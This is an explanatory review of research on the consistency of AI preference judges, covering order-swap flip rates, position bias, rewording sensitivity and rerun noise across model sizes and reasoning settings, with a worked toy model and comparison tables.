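# Do larger or reasoning-trained AI judges give more consistent preference verdicts?

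## What does a preference judge do, and what would make its verdicts consistent?

A preference judge is a language model that reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. It usually applies a written standard, called the principle, which can be as short as "choose the less harmful answer". Developers use its choices, or verdicts, to rank AI models and to train new ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the usual format, in which the judge sees a question and two answers, then names a winner or declares a tie. The paper's best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human raters over 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

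A judge can agree with people on average and still give inconsistent verdicts on individual pairs. Its choice may change when the two responses swap places, or when someone rewords the principle or repeats the same question. Using a larger judge, or one that reasons at length before it answers, might help. Experiments can test this, but readers can easily misread the results unless they understand what a judge does with a pair and the several different things that could make its verdicts more consistent.

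### From a pair of responses to a training signal

Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Response X declines, on the grounds that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and adds that it could land the user in legal trouble. Response Y recommends an app for the job. The principle asks which response is less harmful, and tells the judge to pick the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The wifi exchange and the principle both come from *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who showed that a short list of written principles could replace human labels for harmlessness. (In their paper X is a rewritten version of Y; setting the two side by side as a pair is only for illustration.)

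Almost any judge will pick X, because it is clearly the better response even under a vague principle. The choice would be harder if Y were instead a refusal identical to X except that it left out the warning about legal trouble. The judge would then have to decide whether a wise and friendly person would include the warning, which one reader sees as useful information and another as a lecture. Vagueness starts to matter in a close pair like this, meaning two responses of nearly equal merit under the principle, because reasonable readers could apply the same words and reach different verdicts. The list that Bai and colleagues wrote contains support for both choices. One principle is to watch for encouragement of illegal behaviour, and another is to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

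The labeling is a multiple-choice question. The judge receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". In the basic version, it writes nothing. The software reads the probability the model assigns to each option, rescales the two numbers to add up to one, and stores them as the label. A label of 0.8 for one response carries more information than a label that records only which response won, and Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels trained much better models than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

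The effect of an unstable verdict depends on how the verdicts are used. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these comparisons, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the full set. A preference model is a separate network that gives any single response a score. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The judge is not used at this stage, so its verdicts affect the assistant only through what the preference model learned from them.

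Both responses in each pair came from the same assistant, so they will often have been similar, and close pairs are probably much more common in training than the wifi example suggests. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on both more and less similar answers. One set of questions came with answers from six models of very unequal ability. The other came with six answers from a single model, which is closer to what a judge sees in reinforcement learning. Human graders needed 7.3 minutes per comparison on the mixed answers and 10.4 on the single-model answers. Every judge was also less consistent on the single-model answers.

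Google researchers generalized the method as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the judge, called the labeler, assigns probabilities to the answers "1" and "2". It sees each pair in both orders, and the average of the two results becomes the soft label. These labels train a reward model, which plays the same role as Anthropic's preference model. In a more direct variant, the labeler scores each new response from 1 to 10 during training instead of comparing pairs. Human raters found 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, against 76% for a model trained on human labels, and they liked the two models' summaries equally well. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

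They also warn that a labeler's biases can pass into the model it helps to train. If a judge favors whichever response comes first, averaging its verdicts over both orders gives a near-even label, which does little harm beyond wasting the comparison. But if it favors long answers or refusals, it will do so in both orders and across many pairs, and the reward model will learn that bias even if the verdicts are perfectly consistent.

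### Swapping, rewording and rerunning

An order swap means asking about the same pair again with the responses reversed. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in which response the judge prefers after the swap. A judge that answers "A" both times has flipped, because "A" refers to a different response the second time, while one that answers "A" and then "B" has kept its verdict. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict flips. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed, which is still common practice.

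Position bias differs from flip rate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures it as how far the first slot's share of wins, across both orders, is from one half, so opposite errors cancel. A judge that favors the first slot on half of its unstable pairs and the second slot on the other half has a position bias of zero, but its flip rate may be high. Flip rates from different papers are rarely exactly comparable because studies treat ties differently. Feng and colleagues count a win that becomes a tie after the swap as an inconsistency, whereas Lee and colleagues count only cases where the labeler prefers the same slot twice.

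Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning tests paraphrase sensitivity, which is how often the verdict changes as a result. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has the most careful design so far. In one pair of instructions, the first version asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether the identical statement is "accurate". The judge evaluates each item four times, twice under each wording. Subtracting the judge's agreement with itself under one wording from its agreement between wordings isolates the effect of the rewording. *JudgeSense* does not interpret this difference for any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, because a very noisy judge has little agreement left to lose and its noise can be mistaken for stability.

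Two wordings of an instruction may not mean quite the same thing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests only typos, line breaks and synonyms, arguing that a fully rewritten sentence amounts to a new measuring instrument. Bellibatlu and colleagues concede that their checks on label sets and polarity cannot prove that two instructions ask for the same judgement. The worry is small for words like "accurate" and "correct" but much larger for "wise" and "friendly", because a vague principle has no settled meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. A few principles on Anthropic's list are close to rewordings of each other (two ask for the most helpful, honest and harmless response, in different orders), but others add new content such as family-friendliness, and a judge that changes its verdict between those may be reading them correctly.

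Rerun stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict on exactly the same input. Verdicts can change between runs even at temperature zero, the setting under which a model should always take its most probable next word. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on standard quality comparisons, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the next price tier up, changed between 5% and 10%. The changes were concentrated in close calls. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose to about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. The likely causes are rounding differences when a server processes many requests together and routing inside the model that depends on other users' requests, though Ayyagari did not isolate them.

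"Flip rate" means different things in this literature. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave 29 questions to two small OpenAI judges fifty times each and reported an average flip rate of 13.6%, defined as the share of trials that disagree with the majority. The order of the responses varied randomly between trials, so this figure combines rerun noise with position effects. Yagubyan argues for treating noise, position bias, sensitivity to wording and disagreement between judges separately. That seems right because, as Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always chose the response shown first would give identical verdicts when rerun with the same order, but would have the largest possible position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a weaker form of this pattern, with rerun reliability of at least 0.95 and position bias above 0.10.

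### What counts as reasoning, and what counts as larger

"Reasoning" can refer to a prompt that asks the judge to reason before its verdict, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Bai and colleagues tried adding "Let's think step-by-step" before the verdict. Lee and colleagues had the labeler write an explanation, then fed it back in and asked for the choice. The judge prompt in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), by Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, also asks for an explanation and then a verdict. Lee and colleagues' labelers had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so their results apply only to prompted explanation. The comparison in Constitutional AI doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the step-by-step labels came from a model trained for helpfulness and the direct labels came from a different model.

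In reasoning training, developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, and the model learns to write a long chain of thought before answering. A reasoning-trained judge may differ from an ordinary judge because it thinks before each verdict, but also because the training changed its knowledge and confidence. Comparing off-the-shelf judges of each type doesn't separate these explanations. Norman and colleagues, for instance, group GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 as "thinking-architecture" judges, but that label doesn't specify how much thinking a model did before a given verdict.

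A reasoning budget is a setting that caps how much a reasoning model thinks or requests more thinking. Running one model at several budgets is the cleanest of these comparisons because the weights stay fixed. The length of the reasoning a judge happens to produce on each pair is a poor substitute for the budget, because harder pairs tend to draw both longer reasoning and less stable verdicts. Length and instability could therefore rise together even if extra thinking did no harm.

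Most commercial models are hard to compare by size, meaning their number of parameters, because the companies behind the leading models seldom publish it. Lee and colleagues give the sizes of their Google labelers only as L, S and XS. Norman and colleagues list their 21 judges by provider, release date, tier and price, but price is a poor proxy for size. In April 2026, GPT-oss 120B cost $0.15 per million input tokens, while Qwen 3 8B, with about one-fifteenth the parameters, cost $0.20. Price doesn't reliably track accuracy either. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cost $3.00, but their chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels on one hard benchmark was 0.63 and 0.78, respectively.

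Comparing a flagship with the same company's "mini" version removes some of these differences, but the two may still differ in training data, tuning and release date. Models from one company also share much of their training, so five that show the same pattern provide far less evidence than five independent models would. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 judges by vendor to allow for this, two of their four claims no longer held. Commercial models can also be withdrawn mid-study. Ayyagari had planned to compare two generations of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study. The best evidence on scale comes from the few model families with published sizes and near-identical training.

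### A toy model of a verdict

The following model is an illustration and rests on no data. Let the margin m be how strongly the judge favours X over Y, apart from position and chance. Split it as

m = r + d,

where r is the push from the principle as the judge reads it, and d is the default, the part of the margin that stays whatever principle the judge receives. Let b be the position bias on this pair, positive when it favours the first response, and let s be the amount of noise. The logistic function L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with L(0) equal to one half. The judge then chooses X with probability

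L((m + b)/s) when X comes first, and L((m − b)/s) when X comes second.

The core of the toy model resembles the model in *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), where the strength of preference also keeps its sign when the responses swap, while position bias changes sign. Adding and subtracting the judge's log-odds from the two orders recovers both quantities. A single order gives only their sum, so a real preference for X looks the same as a preference for the first slot. *BayesJudge* includes a term for ties, which the toy model leaves out. The toy model adds the noise scale and the split of the margin.

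We now hold b at 0.5 and cut the noise from 1 to 0.25, for both a clear pair (m = 1) and a close pair (m = 0.2). If the judge picks X with probability p when X comes first and q when X comes second, verdicts from the two orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two reruns with X first disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Pair | Noise s | Chance of X, shown first | Chance of X, shown second | Disagreement between orders | Disagreement between reruns, X first |
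|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (m = 1) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Clear (m = 1) | 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Close (m = 0.2) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Close (m = 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

With the judge's preferences unchanged, less noise reduces disagreement both between reruns and between orders on the clear pair. On the close pair, it cuts disagreement between reruns from about 0.44 to 0.11 but raises disagreement between orders from about 0.53 to 0.74.

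This happens because the position bias is larger than the margin. The two add up to 0.7 with X first and −0.3 with X second, so the judge favours a different response in each order, which noise had been obscuring. As s approaches zero, the probability that the two orders disagree approaches 0 if the margin is larger than the position bias and 1 if it is smaller. The effect of reducing noise on a benchmark's overall flip rate should therefore depend heavily on how many close pairs the benchmark contains.

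Judges that reason before answering tend to end up with probabilities nearer to 0 or 1. This is called sharpening, and in the toy model it is a fall in s. Bai and colleagues saw it in 2022, when their step-by-step labels were so extreme that they had to clamp them to a range around one half. The verdicts depend only on the ratios m/s and b/s. Dividing s by four has exactly the same effect as multiplying both the margin and the position bias by four, so nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether sharpening reduced the judge's noise or strengthened all its preferences, including its preference for a slot.

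The subtraction that Bellibatlu and colleagues use for wording also works for order. Subtracting the average disagreement between reruns in the same order from the disagreement between orders leaves (p − q)², the part that the order itself accounts for. For the noisy judge on the close pair, this is about 0.06 out of 0.53, so nearly all of its apparent order sensitivity is randomness. For the quiet judge, it is 0.51 out of 0.74. A raw flip rate without a rerun baseline could come from either kind of judge. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their inconsistency score mixes order effects with randomness.

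If we remove the position bias instead of the noise, by setting b to zero for the close pair at s = 0.25, disagreement between orders falls from 0.74 to 0.43. But disagreement between reruns with X first rises from 0.11 to 0.43, because the bias had been pushing most of those reruns toward the same verdict.

A judge's verdicts can become more consistent because it reads the principle better, its default grows stronger, its position bias shrinks or its noise falls, and results on one test can improve while results on another worsen. Ideally, a larger or more thoughtful judge would read the principle better, but even that doesn't guarantee more consistent verdicts. If the two wifi refusals are about equally good, an accurate reading moves r towards zero, and a judge with no default and some position bias will then flip more often than when it confidently misread the principle.

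Swaps and reruns can't distinguish r from d. A principle-led judge with r = 0.8 and d = 0.2 has the same margin, 1, as a default-led judge with r = 0.1 and d = 0.9, so with equal bias and noise they get identical results on both tests. Rewording can make the judge that relies less on the principle look more robust. If a clumsy paraphrase halves the push from the principle, r, the principle-led judge's margin drops to 0.6, while the default-led judge's drops only to 0.95.

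To tell the two judges apart, one has to change what the principle asks for. If it is reversed, so that the judge must choose the *more* harmful response, r changes sign. The principle-led judge then goes to −0.6 and switches to Y, while the default-led judge goes to 0.8 and still picks X. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a roughly similar experiment on 1,000 health conversations, which reversed the grading criterion while keeping the conversation and response fixed. The verdict reversed as it should have in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. These low rates suggest a strong default, but they are limited evidence about preference judging because the judge assessed single responses rather than pairs, and a small model wrote the reversed criteria, some of which may have been poor reversals despite a manual check.

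It is harder to say what the default is, and it may change between generations of judges. In 2023 length was the obvious candidate, because Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer even where human raters had chosen the shorter one. But they had asked which assistant was more helpful, so GPT-4 could have been interpreting "helpful" in a way that favored longer answers, rather than falling back on a default. In 2026 Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. A preference for long answers is therefore probably not the main part of any default that current judges have.

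## Are larger judges less swayed by the order of the responses?

In 2023, results from Lee and colleagues suggested that larger judges are less swayed by order. They asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, then swapped the summaries and asked again. The largest model, L, chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for the middle size, S, and 56% for the smallest, XS. They hypothesized that more capable models judge by the content of the summaries, so position affects them less.

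Nearly all of the improvement came between XS and S, and going from S to L gained only three points. The test was also easy, because it used only pairs on which human raters were confident of their preference. L's 18% flip rate on these pairs is therefore weak evidence of how often it would flip on closer ones.

The three labelers also favored different slots. When they picked the same slot twice, L chose the first slot 94% of the time, while S and XS chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. XS's very strong preference for the second slot rules out random guessing as the explanation for its poor result. Random guessing would flip on half of all pairs, which is not far from 56%, but those flips would divide evenly between the slots.

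Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, reported the opposite trend in smaller open models. For each of 100 passages, the models compared every pair of 16 machine-written summaries in both orders. They judged coherence, consistency with the passage, fluency and relevance, under two slightly different prompts. A judge with no position bias would pick the first summary half of the time. FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters picked it 37% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality being judged and the prompt, while the 11-billion version picked it 13% to 26% of the time. For Llama2-chat, the rate was on average 16 percentage points away from half at 7 billion parameters and 22 points away at 13 billion. Liusie and colleagues concluded that larger systems "appear to be more susceptible to bias".

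The Llama2 comparison is less reliable than the FlanT5 one because the smaller model's bias depended heavily on the prompt. The second prompt differed from the first only by adding the label "Passage:" before the text and the words "relative to the passage" to the question. When judging consistency, Llama2-chat 7B picked the first summary 17% of the time with the first prompt and 56% with the second, while the 13B model moved only from 37% to 30%. The smaller model's position bias therefore looks mild on average partly because its direction changed between prompts.

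### What a net bias can hide

The two results from 2023 conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues counted flips, while Liusie and colleagues measured position bias, the net preference for a slot.

Suppose a judge has to choose a winner, with no ties, and flips on a share F of pairs. Suppose also that a fraction s of those flips favor the first slot. On every pair where the judge keeps its verdict, each slot wins once, so these pairs always contribute exactly one half. The first slot's overall share of wins is then

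(1 − F)/2 + F·s,

and its distance from one half, the net position bias, is F(s − 1/2). A net bias can therefore never be larger than half the flip rate, so doubling a net bias gives the lowest flip rate that could have produced it.

For the PaLM 2 labelers, this gives a net bias of about +0.08 for L, −0.09 for S and −0.27 for XS, so L and S are about equally biased, in opposite directions. The 11B FlanT5 judge was 0.29 away from one half on average, so it must have flipped on at least 59% of pairs. For the 3B judge, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16%, but the true rate could be far higher. The FlanT5 results therefore show that the larger judge was very sensitive to order, but not that the smaller one was less sensitive.

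A developer can easily correct a one-sided bias by changing the probability a judge needs to pick the first response. Liusie and colleagues changed it from one half to whatever value made both slots win equally often. When the judges compared summaries for consistency, this raised the accuracy of the 11B FlanT5 judge from 70.3% to 76.7%, while that of the 3B judge barely changed (82.0% to 82.1%). A new threshold doesn't reduce flips that already cancel out. For this reason, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15 judges on 22 tasks with over 150,000 judgments, separates three properties: whether a judge repeats its verdict, whether it keeps the verdict after a swap, and whether it treats the slots evenly when it does not.

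The theoretical model that Zhang and colleagues use gives some reason to expect a judge's flips to favor one slot. It assumes that each judge has a fixed position bias, so the judge favors the same slot whenever that bias outweighs its preference between two responses. The PaLM 2 labelers fit this model well, with over 90% of each labeler's flips favoring one slot. Llama2-chat 7B doesn't fit it, because its preferred slot changed with the wording and with the quality it was judging.

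A larger judge could change its verdict less often when the order is swapped because it has less position bias or because it detects larger differences between the responses. Only less position bias would be certain to help when the responses don't really differ.

### Commercial judges in 2026

In the largest recent comparison, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero. Net position bias on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the smallest model in the study. They conclude that frontier models are systematically less biased than small or cheap ones.

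They also published flip rates for 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The table shows some of these rates.

| Judge | Net position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.164 |
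| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not published | not published |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.121 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |

If price is a guide to size, the three Claude models fall in the expected order on all three measures, though Haiku 4.5 is also about four months older than the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash show the largest gap in the study, but size is not the only difference between them. To keep the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning for most of the models that have it, but they left Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 128 reasoning tokens and gave Flash none. Because of these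 limits, the study also doesn't test whether reasoning reduces position bias. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three "thinking-architecture" judges would have a bias below 0.05, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but all three were running with little or no thinking.

OpenAI's models don't follow the pattern. GPT-5.4 has a net bias of 0.083, while GPT-5.4-mini has a net bias of only 0.013. Size made almost no difference in the two previous generations. Net bias was 0.045 for GPT-4o and 0.047 for GPT-4o-mini, then 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini.

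GPT-5.4-mini changes its verdict more often than the full GPT-5.4, with a flip rate of 0.137 against 0.114, even though its net bias is smaller. Its changes divide almost evenly between the slots, so they mostly cancel in the net bias, as described above. The cancellation is even clearer for MiniMax M2.7, which has a net bias of 0.020 but a flip rate of 0.181, nearly as high as that of Qwen 3 8B.

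Much of this cancelling is probably noise, since GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7 also had the lowest rerun stability in the group, and random changes should not favor either slot. The published rerun figures allow a rough correction. On MT-Bench, two runs on identical input disagree on about 7% of items for GPT-5.4 and about 11% for GPT-5.4-mini. Subtracting these from the flip rates leaves an order effect of about 4 points for the full model and 2 for the mini. On JudgeBench, the same subtraction gives about 4 points for the full model and 6 for the mini. I don't think this evidence shows which of the two is less swayed by order, though the mini is clearly the noisier judge.

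The same correction strengthens the Claude result. On MT-Bench, the flip rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are no higher than their rates of disagreement between reruns, so randomness alone could account for their flips. Haiku 4.5's flip rate is roughly five points higher than its rerun noise would explain.

The net bias figures also call for some caution because nine of the 17 exceed half of the judge's flip rate, which would be impossible without ties. MT-Bench allows ties, which may explain this. If ties count in the total, they lower the first slot's share of wins below one half even when the judge favors neither slot. The flip rates are a safer guide, and they give more support to the idea that larger models are more consistent. In both the Claude and GPT-5.4 families, the most expensive model flips least on both benchmarks.

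### Three sizes of Qwen3

A model family with published sizes makes a better test, and SAGE, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, provides one. Its 650 questions come from an existing benchmark for reward models and from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs, and the judge sees every pair in both orders, so a full run takes 19,500 judgments. The easy set uses the mixed answers described earlier, and the hard set uses the single-model answers.

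The instability score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree, including cases where a win becomes a tie. Three of the 13 judges belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Judge | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set | Hard set, safety questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.126 | 0.388 | 0.346 |
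| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 0.162 | 0.413 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 0.098 | 0.331 | 0.268 |

The largest judge is the least swayed by the order of the responses, but the 30B judge is more swayed than the 4B one. The two larger models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The 30B model therefore uses only about 3 billion parameters on any one token, fewer than the 4B model does. All three columns improve as the number of parameters used per token increases. That number may explain the differences between the judges, but three models are too few to establish this.

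The larger model wasn't more stable in an older family from the same study either. Qwen2.5 uses all of its parameters on every token, and on the hard set its 3B version scored 0.687 and its 7B version scored 0.815, where higher scores mean less stability. Other developers fine-tuned these two models for judging, in a series called M-Prometheus, and the scores fell to 0.490 and 0.528. The larger model was still less stable, and fine-tuning changed the scores more than size did.

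The 30B judge's score may depend heavily on the experimental setup. Ten repeated runs gave almost identical overall scores, so sampling luck doesn't explain the gap between the 4B and 30B judges. But when Feng and colleagues tested both again as baselines for an experiment on debating judges, the 30B judge scored 0.649 on the hard set instead of 0.413, while the 4B judge's score hardly changed, at 0.386. Something in the setup changed the 30B judge's score by much more than the difference between any two sizes of Qwen3.

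SAGE's results for Gemini 2.5 also differ from those of Norman and colleagues. Pro did only slightly better than Flash, scoring 0.072 against 0.087 on the easy set and 0.250 against 0.269 on the hard set, so the very large gap in net bias that they found looks specific to their setup.

### Close pairs

On SAGE, the difficulty of the comparison can affect a judge's consistency more than the choice of judge does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest of the 13 judges, scored 0.250 on the hard set, where lower scores mean more consistent verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model and one of the two least steady judges, did better than that on the easy set, with 0.221.

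Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the hard answers, so the difficulty could have been specific to that model's writing. To check, Feng and colleagues generated a second hard set with Qwen3 235B. The one judge they tested on it scored 0.386, compared with 0.388 on the original set.

People also struggle with these pairs. Graduate-level annotators had an instability of 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, where Qwen3 235B had about the same instability. A different person judged each order, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any position bias. A single person judging both orders might be more consistent.

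Judges seem to be inconsistent partly because they don't apply the same criteria every time. In another experiment, instability fell by 16.1% when the judge first wrote a list of criteria for each question and then used that list for all 15 pairs. Going from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 235B on the hard set reduces instability by about 15%. If the two figures are comparable, writing down the criteria helped about as much as a nearly sixtyfold increase in total parameters. This matters for vague principles, which leave the judge to work out the criteria itself.

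The flip rates that Norman and colleagues report also rise with difficulty. The median rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and 13 of the 17 judges flipped more often. GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled, from 0.127 to 0.380, and Llama 3.3 70B's slightly more than tripled, from 0.077 to 0.253. A judge can therefore be steady on ordinary chatbot answers and still flip often on harder tasks.

The flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell instead, from 0.038 to 0.022 and from 0.035 to 0.020 respectively. Norman and colleagues take this as a sign that some current systems are more stable on harder items. But the counts are small, at about eight and seven flips in 350 pairs, compared with 13 and 12 at the MT-Bench rates. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 also improved slightly, by amounts well within the range of chance.

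The improvement may be partly luck, but these two judges did not get worse, probably because JudgeBench pairs are not close for them. One answer to a math or coding problem is right and the other is wrong. A judge that can solve the problem will find a large difference between the two, while a judge that can't can only compare their style. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer over 95% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini. A more capable judge will therefore find fewer pairs close wherever one answer is correct. This is much less obviously true for a principle like "choose the less harmful answer". When two refusals differ only in whether they mention legal trouble, there may be no hidden fact for a better judge to discover.

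In April, Lech Mazur (2026) tested something nearer to that situation with a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story, in both orders, and may decline to pick a winner. Among pairs where the judge was decisive, the median model changed its pick when the order was swapped 45% of the time. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, was the worst at 66%. Averaged over all models, the story shown first won 63% of the time and was rated about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, although Mistral Large 3 strongly favored the story shown second.

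Coin tossing would produce a median close to 45%, but it would not favor the first story or give a flip rate of 66%. By the reasoning above, a quiet judge that sees almost no difference between two stories should flip nearly every time if it has even a slight slot preference. A capable judge could therefore have a very high flip rate on this test, and that rate is weak evidence of how it would handle clear pairs. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 flipped on only 11% of pairs.

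Because judges could decline to choose, a low flip rate can come with few usable verdicts. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but gave usable verdicts on only 55% of cases. Mazur considered ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best overall because they combined fairly low flip rates with good coverage. But DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest net position bias of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, so a good result on one set of pairs doesn't guarantee a good result on another. GPT-5.4's last place should also count slightly less, because Mazur built the benchmark after becoming annoyed by GPT-5.4's order-dependent verdicts.

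In most of these tests, judges choose which response is better in general. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) instead gave judges a scoring rubric and had them choose the better of two student essays. Mistral-7B contradicted itself on 51.4% of pairs when the essays swapped places. *LCES* counted each contradiction as a tie and calculated a score for every essay from all the comparisons, including the ties. On one collection of essays, Mistral-7B's agreement with human graders was 0.617, where 1 is perfect, not far below GPT-4o's 0.653. On a second collection it was only 0.536, against 0.658 for GPT-4o-mini. A small judge that flips on half of its pairs can still be useful to a developer who always runs both orders, but many of the comparisons will end up as ties.

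## Do larger judges hold their verdict when a vague principle is reworded?

A judge has no good reason to change its verdict when the order of two responses is swapped, because the question stays the same. Rewording a principle, however, can change the question.

For example, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a project in which members of the public helped write principles for an Anthropic model, and it lists some that closely resemble the company's own. On privacy, the public's principle is "Choose the response that least invades privacy", while Anthropic's asks for the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others".

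Suppose a user writes that their flatmate Sam has been depressed, and asks how to read Sam's messages without Sam noticing. Response X explains how to get into a locked phone and doesn't mention Sam. Response Y declines and suggests talking to Sam about the depression. Y is clearly better under the public's wording, because X helps the user invade Sam's privacy. There is a case for X under Anthropic's wording, because X contains no personal information, while Y repeats a fact about Sam's health. A judge that applies the principle according to its purpose will pick Y under both wordings, but one that applies it literally will switch to X under Anthropic's.

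In the toy model, rewording changes r, the push from the principle, but not the position bias. A larger judge might change its verdict less often because it understands the intent behind both wordings, or more often because it notices a real difference that a smaller judge misses.

Most experimenters avoid this problem by choosing wordings so close in meaning that any change of verdict counts as an error. That makes the results easier to interpret but less informative about vague principles.

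### Different sizes from the same family

The best evidence on judge size comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is accurate, rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two responses. The last task is ordinary preference judging, but without a written principle. The versions of its instructions differ only in whether they ask for the "better" response, the "stronger" one, or the one "of higher quality".

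Across 25 judges, rewording the principle reduced agreement by an average of 18 percentage points on coherence, 6 on factuality, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance, after subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself on identical input. Much of the coherence drop comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. The drop shrank to 7 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low.

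They conclude from three sizes of Qwen3 that parameter count does not predict stability, but two pairs of Meta models in their results suggest that it does. The table shows how many points of agreement each judge lost to rewording. An asterisk marks figures that are unreliable because the judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of reruns.

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
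|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6.0 | 16.8* | 3.2 | 6.5* |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.2 | 20.4* | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.4 | 27.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 22.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.2 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.0 | 22.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

On all four tasks, the 70B Llama model lost less agreement than the 8B model, and Maverick lost less than Scout. Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Maverick has 128 expert sub-networks and Scout has 16. The number of parameters used per token therefore can't explain the difference between these two, though it might explain the order-swap results for Qwen3.

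This is still modest evidence. All four Llama models come from one company, and the 8B and 70B models belong to different releases, so they differ in more than size. The preference task has only 130 pairs, and the uncertainty ranges for the 8B and 70B models overlap on that task.

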